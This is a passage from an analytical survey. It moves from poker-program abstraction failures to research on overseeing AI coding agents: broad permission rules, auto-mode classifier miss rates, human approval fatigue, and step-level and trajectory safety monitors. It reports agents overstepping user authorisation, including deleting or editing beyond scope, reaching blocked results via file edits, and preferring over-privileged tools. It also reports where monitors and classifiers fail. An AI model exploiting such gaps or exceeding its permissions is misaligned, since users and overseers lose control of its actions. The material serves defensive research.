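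In the other, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest listed size. The translation rule had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and did so. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its chips. An opponent who makes 100 such raises has a 95% chance of causing this error at least once. Ganzfried warns that these errors add up against people who know about them and try to cause them. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, apparently considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

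### Grouped cards did more damage than grouped bets

Most competition programs also grouped hands of similar strength and played every hand in a group the same way. Lisý and Bowling tested four of these programs. The table shows how much each lost, in mBB/h, when the test player could bet in the last two rounds.

| Program | Opponent bets the pot or everything | Opponent uses the program's own list | Opponent uses 55 sizes |
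|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 4,743 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,789 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | List unknown | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | List unknown | 3,302 |
| Program with ungrouped cards | −536 | −536 | 2,403 |

An opponent who uses only the bet sizes on a program's own list never triggers translation, but both versions of Hyperborean lost over 4,700 mBB/h to such an opponent. Allowing unlisted sizes increased the 2013 version's loss by about 7% and did not increase the 2014 version's. Lisý and Bowling therefore blame grouping cards considerably more than grouping bets. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* cites the same experiments but attributes the best programs' heavy losses to translation. The figures support that explanation for the program with ungrouped cards, but not for Hyperborean.

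However, these measurements don't show how much the competition programs could lose to unlisted bets. The test player looks only one action ahead and sometimes did worse with more options, as it did against Slumbot, so a better opponent might gain more from unlisted bets. The designers also faced a trade-off, because a program that stores a separate strategy for every hand of cards has room for very few bet sizes.

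Matches between programs revealed little of this. The top three programs in the 2016 competition, all of which grouped both cards and bets, finished within 24 mBB/h of each other. Slumbot beat Act1 in direct play, although Act1 lost less to the test player. A good record against similar programs is therefore weak evidence of how much a program could lose to a hostile opponent.

### Solving the position afresh

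In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), Brown and Sandholm proposed nested subgame solving as a remedy that avoids translation. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program adds that exact bet to its model and computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand. It repeats this after each further unlisted bet.

The best reply depends on what the opponent could have gained by doing something else. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can either sell the coin, which is worth $0.50 on average if it landed heads and −$0.50 if it landed tails, or let the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two sale values are swapped, the best proportion becomes 75%, even though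 the payoffs for guessing stay the same.

The program therefore starts the new calculation with an imaginary choice for the opponent, who can either continue with the unlisted bet or take a payoff equal to an estimate of what the listed actions would have earned. This pushes the program towards replies that make the unlisted bet no more profitable than the listed actions. The protection depends on how accurate the estimates are. For one version of the method, Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the correct value, exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest that re-solving could achieve.

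One test of this effect used a shortened form of hold'em with no grouping of cards. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the other player's program left out only the middle size. With randomised translation, the program's exploitability was 1,465 mBB/h. Re-solving cut this to between 119 and 150 mBB/h, depending on the version.

Careless re-solving can make matters worse. In another experiment, Brown and Sandholm used re-solving to correct for grouped cards. When the program assumed that the opponent had played as predicted up to that point, its exploitability rose from 41 to 397 mBB/h. The best of the versions that considered the opponent's alternatives lowered it from 41 to 9 mBB/h.

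Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The match doesn't show how much nested solving contributed, because Libratus had other improvements too, but the shortened game isolates its effect.

### Learned groupings in 2026

Recent programs can learn which bets to use. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, trained a neural network that draws its bets from five bell curves and adjusts their centres and widths as it plays against itself. It trains against many bet sizes and responds to the actual bet, so it needs no translation. After four days of training on a single graphics chip, it played about evenly with a newer version of Slumbot over 900,000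 hands.

Early versions of the program had a problem similar to the forgetting in Saunders and colleagues' Pong agents. Some bets stopped coming up in training, and the network's responses to them got worse. Its results kept improving against its own earlier versions but became much worse against Slumbot. The researchers made the program choose an option at random 1% of the time and limited how low training could push any option's probability.

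The local best response test player lost about 1,623 mBB/h to the finished program. This is encouraging, but the test player could only fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. It also lost to the program with ungrouped cards when it had those same options, and then beat that program by 2,403 mBB/h when it could bet other sizes. Kubíček and colleagues have removed the cause of that failure, but their test would not have detected it.

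Match results also give no upper limit on a program's exploitability. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that their own program beat Slumbot by 194 mBB/h, which shows only that it is much stronger than Slumbot in direct play.

*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a language model to group poker hands. The model reads the rules, proposes features such as how easily a later card could make a hand lose, and scores each hand on them. The k-means algorithm then clusters the hands by their scores. In two late-stage positions, the researchers compared these clusters with the standard groups, which are based on each hand's average chance of winning. With 100 groups, the language model's clusters were 62% less exploitable, because they could separate hands with the same average strength but different risks. With only 20 groups, they were 28% more exploitable.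 Clusters from a weaker model, also with 100 groups, were two to four times as exploitable as the standard ones.

*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* learned its card groups partly from records of play, the way language software learns which words are similar. In two small poker games, these groups usually beat random ones but lost to a simple ranking of hands by strength. More groups generally helped, though the paper notes that finer groups can sometimes increase exploitability.

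### How far the poker results carry over

In poker, a group of actions can be nearly harmless when everyone sticks to the expected actions but lead to large losses when an opponent doesn't. The harm can be measured in chips lost, and most fields have no comparable measure. In small games, researchers can calculate the worst possible loss exactly. In the full game they have only lower bounds, but even these show that several leading programs could lose more than they would by folding every hand.

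The opponent in these tests was unusually well informed, because local best response requires knowing how the program would act with every hand it could hold. An outsider would have to learn this by playing. The professionals who faced Claudico still found its weakness, with thousands of hands to practise on and prize money to play for. Many deployed systems are used mostly by people who aren't trying to make them fail, so the poker figures would overstate how often those systems take a bad action.

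Poker can also understate the harm from each failure. The program with ungrouped cards started each hand with 100 big blinds, the most it could lose in that hand. Its average loss of 2,403 mBB/h was 2.4% of its chips, and it got a full stack again for the next hand. When an agent deletes a company's records, the loss has no such limit and isn't reset afterwards. The poker figures are also averages over many hands, so they don't show whether the losses came from a few disasters or many moderate mistakes. They are good evidence that an opponent can find and exploit the bad actions in a group, but they don't measure rare, dangerous actions.

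The remedy is harder to apply outside poker than the problem is to find there. A poker program can re-solve a position after any bet, even one it has never seen, because the rules specify everything that could follow. An overseer in another setting can also examine the actual action instead of its group, but usually has to judge the consequences without a complete set of rules.

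## Permission rules that approve whole categories of commands

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's computer, where one bad command can permanently destroy work, so users depend on checks that stop harmful commands. The argument's fourth premise is that no finer check catches the dangerous action. This premise can be tested directly for coding agents, because researchers have measured how users set up these checks and how often the checks fail.

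### How an agent gets permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives details such as which file to read. A surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. The most powerful tool is usually the shell, which runs any text command the user could type.

The surrounding program can ask the user for approval before it carries out a call. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the standard manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or to run most shell commands. A user who answers "Yes, don't ask again" to a shell command creates an allow rule, which lets similar commands run in that project without approval from then on. Users can also write allow rules themselves.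 A rule can cover one exact command, every command that starts with certain words, or all shell commands.

An allow rule that covers more than one exact command approves a group of actions. The user decides once, usually after seeing a single example, and that decision applies to every later command that fits the pattern.

### One label for routine and destructive commands

A program that lists the files in a folder does much the same thing every time, but a script interpreter such as Python carries out whatever instructions are in the script. A command that begins with "python" can add up a column of figures or delete the only copy of them. It can also use the network and start other programs. Permission to run an interpreter on any script is therefore close to permission to do anything the user's account can do.

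Some other programs have the same problem as interpreters. Anthropic warns that some tools run another command inside a prepared environment, so a rule that allows such a tool also allows whatever command comes after its name. A rule that forbids access to a file has a similar gap, because it stops the agent's built-in file tools and common file commands but not a script that opens the file directly.

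These rules satisfy the first two premises of the argument. The group contains actions far worse than the rest, and replacing a harmless script with a destructive one doesn't change the words the rule checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions, overwrites and leaked passwords. In 52 of them, a contributing cause was a filter that checked a command's text rather than its effect. Such filters fail both because one command can have many effects and because different commands can have the same effect. In one report, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a word in one file. The approval prompt included an option to allow that editing command without asking again, which would also have allowed edits to other files.

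### How common broad rules are

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that were "essentially equivalent in practice" to doing so. If those two figures are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if they are percentages of rule-writers, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

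These figures show how many users had switched off the finer check, but not how often harm followed. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports. Those reports don't show how often it leads to harm either, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Users may approve broad rules without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. It concludes that a tool shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that the user wants a permanent rule.

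### Why the automatic reviewer sets these rules aside

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a language model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools, commands covered by the user's allow rules, and edits to files in the project folder run immediately, without the classifier's review. Most other actions, including the remaining shell commands, go to the classifier.

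Auto mode applies allow rules before the classifier, so a rule allowing all Python scripts would let every script run unchecked. It therefore ignores rules that allow the whole shell, any script in an interpreter, or any command run through a package manager. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete, so some rules may still let commands bypass the classifier.

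The classifier has instructions to judge a command by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should consider the script's contents, and it should treat a chain of commands as one action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that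 rate, if one command in 10,000 were dangerous, it would block about 40 harmless commands for every dangerous one it encountered.

### Do people catch dangerous commands one at a time?

An alternative to a broad rule is to ask the user about every command, but users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. To find out what reviewers miss, researchers have to plant commands they know are dangerous.

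Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

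| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers therefore added almost no protection.

People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

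The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may understate how well users protect work they care about. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Even so, the gap is so large that a user's approval of a command is weak evidence that someone has checked it.

Data from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

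### When the automatic reviewer also fails

The classifier's 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on 128 requests with deliberately vague limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel some old computing jobs when other people's jobs have similar names. The agent attempted 142 changes outside the permitted scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

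Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. When the usual command for deleting stored items was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect in this test. It wasn't trying to evade the check. "Edits inside the project" is therefore another approved category that can contain a dangerous action. The classifier reviewed the other 91 changes and allowed 64 of them (70%). Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with the earlier 17%, because their test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

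Many of these failures had more to do with missing information than with the unit of judgement. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of three coding agents. The automatic reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. But 132 of the 143 actions broke only rules that nobody had stated, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files.

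When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. In new runs with the rules stated, none of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action. Switching to stronger models did not reliably help. The added rules were complete and correct because they came from the test's answer key, whereas a real user might forget one.

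### What the rejection of plans can show

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This shows that people don't approve everything automatically, and may suggest that they review plans more carefully than single actions.

The two rates count different things, however. If a task produces 16 prompts and the user rejects each with a probability of 3%, the chance of at least one rejection is

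$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%.$$

This assumes the decisions are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows that a large gap per dialogue could disappear when measured per task.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan may be based on a misreading of the request or include an ugly design, and it's easy to change because the work hasn't begun. The 39% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users caught or approved.

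According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, while plans are among the most informative things users see. Any advantage of plans could come from reviewing several actions together, from the extra detail or from fewer interruptions. To separate these effects, researchers could put the same dangerous step in plans and in single requests, and vary the amount of explanation in both.

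Even when a user reviews a plan carefully, the agent still chooses the specific commands. For example, a user who approves "remove the old test files" hasn't seen which files the agent will delete. Reviewing plans may be a good way to check the goal, but the commands need a separate check. Some users watch the agent as it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

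### Categories based on consequences

Another remedy is to group actions by what they do instead of by the program that does them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action themselves, a second had help from an automatic reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

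People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 54% for those with the automatic reviewer and 40% for those with category rules. Most failures in the category-rules group came from people's decisions rather than the rules themselves. Participants in that group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 at the prompt and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study doesn't show why people with category rules approved more at the prompt, and participants had nothing real at stake.

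Three of the four categories contained both wanted and unwanted actions, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for every action in them. For example, booking the airport ride the user had requested and buying an unrequested lounge pass both counted as spending money. A rule also based on the amount or recipient could distinguish them.

The 60% is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants read plain descriptions rather than shell commands, saw at most 18 prompts, and often encountered unwanted actions. Any of these differences could have helped them. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), simulations with an assumed model of fatigue suggest that showing fewer prompts helps only if the prompts that remain are the important ones.

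### Rules about arguments and effects

A rule can also check a command's arguments, the details that follow the program's name. This works well for an exact command, but Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict arguments "fragile". A rule meant to limit downloads to one website may not recognise a permitted request if its options are in a different order. A web address may also redirect to another site, which can make it hard to tell where a request will end up.

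An overseer sometimes can't tell whether a command is safe even from its full text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another the project's own instructions make the same command delete the source code.

Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

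1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts.
3. A language model reads a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

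The researchers built 102 tasks in which a routine-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The reviewing model blocked 62% of the safe twins without the report and 1% with it. With the report, it also blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode.

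This approach suits rare effects because Caper keeps the result of the same run that it inspected. If a script deletes files once in 10,000 runs, the deletion appears in the report for that run, even if nobody has seen it before. But the reviewer must still recognise the deletion as harmful. A script could also delay its damage, and restoring a snapshot can't recall a message or payment that has left the computer. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore block outside connections during the trial run, which makes the method harder to use for tasks that need them.

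Zhong and colleagues apply rules to files instead of commands. Their file system, YoloFS, holds changes back until the user accepts them and prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. A rule that protects a password file therefore covers any command that would open it. The rule still groups actions, but by their effect on something the user wants to protect.

### Giving agents less power

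A designer can also remove dangerous actions before the agent chooses. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the authority its current task requires. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent summarising an email. It doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. If it has them, an attacker could hide instructions in the email that trick it into using them.

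Their method shows the agent a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. An agent can't call a tool that the surrounding program withholds, so the third premise is false for that tool. The protection fails if text in an email can forge the authorisation, and it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it legitimately has. The second limitation is serious for coding agents, because many need an interpreter to do their work. They need limits on what the interpreter can reach, such as an isolated workspace without the user's passwords.

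Agents sometimes choose a broader tool when a more limited one would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three tools with limited powers and three with broader powers, any of which could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that read only the calendar or with one that could also open emails and files. The limited tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broader tool before trying all the limited ones.

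Six of the 11 models chose a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool straight away in only five tasks, but did so in another 48 after temporary errors had caused one or two limited tools to fail. A record of an agent's behaviour when everything works may therefore understate how often it will use its strongest tools when something breaks.

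General safety training, which taught a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of such tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

ToolPrivBench may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. A person might reasonably try a stronger tool after two others had failed. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also points out that real tools are often complementary, not interchangeable. In addition, the benchmark measures the choice of a powerful tool, not the damage done with it.

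While building the benchmark, Yang, Bu and colleagues examined 3,600 existing tools and found that a tool's subject category poorly predicted how much power it had. A permission rule for "database tools" or "business tools" could therefore cover both a tool that only looks up records and one that can delete them.

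## Harm that appears only across a sequence of steps

Broad permission rules judge too many actions at once. Checking every command separately would close many of the gaps this leaves, but it can miss harm that comes from a combination of commands, because the commands are never judged together.

### Two permitted steps that leak data

Suppose a company lets an agent read confidential customer files to answer questions, and send email because employees often ask it to. One day the agent reads a customer's file and then emails the details to another company. It had permission for both steps, but together they leak data. A reviewer who considers each step alone must either approve both, which allows the leak, or block one kind of step, which would stop a lot of ordinary work.

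Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift. A run with actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ drifts if it breaks a safety rule as a whole even though

$$\text{safe}(a_t \mid \text{context}_t) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

The context is whatever the judge considers besides the action itself. Without context, an email containing details from a confidential file may look like any other. A judge that also sees the earlier steps can tell where the details came from, and so would no longer count the email as safe. Whether a judge flags the run can therefore depend on the context it considers.

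Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor tracks three facts about the run so far: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Fixed rules convert these facts into a risk level of safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has only read sensitive data is rated "mild". If it then does something irreversible over the network, it reaches "violated" and stays there.

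The researchers used 285 recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. The chance of a violation within $h$ steps of starting at level $i$ is the entry $[\mathbf{P}^h]_{i,\text{violated}}$, where $\mathbf{P}$ is the table of these probabilities. The monitor intervenes when this chance exceeds a threshold.

All 357 runs came from Claude Sonnet working on 40 simulated tasks, and the danger depended heavily on the kind of task.

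| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. Pooling all four kinds of task misleadingly made "mild" look more dangerous than "critical" (46% against 30% within five steps), partly because a disproportionate share of the mild cases came from communication tasks.

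On 72 test runs, the monitor did much better than its rivals and gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning:

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Risk-level monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

However, the monitor was also given the type of task, and that alone could explain its score. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the first step would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs in the full set (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%).

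The labels are also crude. They depend mostly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, so an email that properly left out all personal details could still count as a leak. Some of the language model's apparent misses may therefore have been correct. The model's three-step history was also short for runs that averaged eight steps, and adding it changed the results by only two detections and three false alarms. The study defines drift clearly but provides weak evidence about how often agents leak data or how much history helps a judge.

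### Harm from waiting and from steps never taken

A run can also become dangerous while the agent does nothing objectionable. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a package. A safety rule forbids it to leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and leaving the room are both allowed, but the agent breaks the rule if it is still away after 10 minutes.

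Their monitor also learns from past runs, and it intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. In household tasks, prompting the agent again when risk rose cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent under the strictest setting cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

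In other cases, the harm comes from a step that the agent never takes. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a required safety step that an agent has not performed. One of their agents added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature passed its functional tests, but the agent never added a server check to reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working after it should have ended.

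Feng and colleagues examined code that worked as requested but might still be insecure. Among GLM-5.3 runs, 56.9% had an unfulfilled obligation and 30.0% included a forbidden action. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 45.6% and 33.5%. Since 80.8% of the GLM-5.3 runs were unsafe in at least one way, a perfect detector of forbidden actions would still have missed 63% of the unsafe runs. The exact split is uncertain because another language model assigned the labels and the distinction depends partly on wording. For example, the same run could be described as leaving out an expiry check, which is an unfulfilled obligation, or as submitting a login system without one, which is a forbidden action.

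An omission becomes definite only when the agent stops, because until then it could still take the missing step. Feng and colleagues therefore intervened when an agent first tried to finish. They had a guard model, a language model that checks an agent's behaviour, list the remaining steps. Without guidance, the agent produced working and secure code for 12 of 186 tasks. A general reminder to recheck safety raised this to 15, and the guard model's list raised it to 28. The number of working solutions barely changed, from 51 to 50.

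That guard model, ObligationGuard, was trained on 40,000 artificial examples. In a test with 120 runs that contained obligations and 120 that didn't, it found 57.5% of the obligations and raised a false alarm on 10.8% of the runs without any. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49.0% and raised a false alarm on 20.8%. Three existing guard models each found at most 5.6%. Feng and colleagues attribute these low rates partly to training that focuses on forbidden actions.

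### Three ways to judge a run

A guard that judges each step alone can block an action that is harmful by itself, such as deleting a database, before it happens. But it can catch an email that leaks information only if the text reveals the leak. Because the guard has to treat steps that look alike in the same way, it can catch more leaks only by blocking more harmless emails.

A guard that also sees the earlier steps can connect the email to the confidential file in time to stop it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that reads the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, all the earlier steps and the agent's proposed next action. For training, they generated runs with one risky step, then rewrote each run from that step onwards so that the agent refused or found a safe alternative. Both versions begin the same way, so the guard has to learn from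 the decision itself. Other examples used the same tools harmlessly, to stop the guard from treating a tool's name as a sign of danger.

The researchers then used the guard to supervise a running agent. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether instructions hidden in data can hijack an agent, while AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests.

| Test | Attack success or harm score, without and with the guard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the guard |
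|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and together the checks took up 7% of the time per task on AgentDojo. The main drawback was lost work, particularly on AgentHarm.

Judging every step also gives a guard many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, independently of one another, the chance that it interrupts a harmless run of 20 steps is

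$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

A guard that checks only the finished run can raise at most one false alarm per run, and it can detect whether the agent ever took a required step. But by then any harmful action, such as sending an email, has already happened, so the verdict is useful mainly for repairing damage, auditing and training. Even a finished run can be too little to reveal misuse, since some misuse is visible only across many accounts.

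*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares many guards on five sets of recorded runs. Each guard judged the runs as they unfolded, and a single alarm counted as an interruption. The table shows some of the results, including those for two sizes of the paper's own guard, StepSafe.

| Guard | Designed to judge | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | Finished runs | 4.7% | 65.3% |
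| AgentDoG | Finished runs | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | Steps with history | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe-4B | Steps with history | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | Steps with history, and finished runs | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts and answers | 47.0% | 19.1% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG let the fewest harmful runs through because they interrupted most runs, harmful or not. This result counts against using them as live guards, but it doesn't show that judging finished runs causes false alarms, because this test made them judge unfinished ones. On unfinished runs from the ATBench test set, their accuracy fell to chance, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured 65% for ShieldAgent and 62% for AgentDoG on complete ATBench runs. The two teams may have used different settings, but a guard designed for finished runs may well misread one still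 in progress.

### When stopping still helps

A guard that monitors an agent during a run has to decide when to intervene as well as whether the run is unsafe. Gu and colleagues mark three points in each unsafe run. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the rules, and the last preventable step is the last one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. For example, an agent might add customers' phone numbers to a report for outsiders (the signal), put the report in a folder that outsiders can open (the boundary) and then send them the link (the last preventable step).

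At each step, the guard can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. During training, the reward for each choice depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
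| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The smaller version of StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs and one action earlier in another 29.4%. It intervened two or more actions earlier in 19.5%, and too late or not at all in 21.3%.

A test that ignores timing can make a guard look better than it is, because it counts alarms that came too late. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs at some point but only 24.4% in time to prevent the harm.

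Stopping early prevents the harm too, but the same early steps also occur in harmless runs. Gu and colleagues generated 512 pairs of training runs that are identical until the boundary, where one becomes harmful and the other doesn't. An alarm before the boundary would stop both. If only one in 10,000 runs with a given beginning were harmful, a guard that stopped them all early would interrupt 9,999 harmless runs for each harmful one. An operator might accept this to prevent a catastrophe, but not to prevent an ordinary mistake.

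The main problem for the 16 models tested in *PASTABench* was stopping too early. The benchmark's optimal window for stopping opens at the first observable sign of risk and closes just before the turn that triggers irreversible harm. This deadline is slightly stricter than Gu and colleagues', because a *PASTABench* monitor judges each turn after it happens, whereas StepSafe can block a harmful action when the agent proposes it.

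On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in only 0.4%. GPT-4o had the best overall score, stopping within the window and naming the correct type of risk in 40.7% of runs. All the models are now at least a generation old, so newer ones may do better.

One run shows how wide the window can be. An agent booking a flight reached an ordinary payment step in round 2, and the first sign of trouble, a mismatched name, appeared in round 6. Llama-3.1-8B stopped the agent in round 2, apparently because of the payment, while GPT-4o did not stop it until the mismatch appeared. In other runs, the researchers replaced alarming words with neutral ones, such as "transfer" with "fund relay". This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,139 decisions from too early to within the window, so some of its early stops had been reactions to the wording.

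The monitors also couldn't see the user's original request, so they couldn't tell whether the user had asked for a payment. This may explain some of the early stops. Every run in the test eventually became dangerous, so the results don't show how often these models would interrupt a completely safe run.
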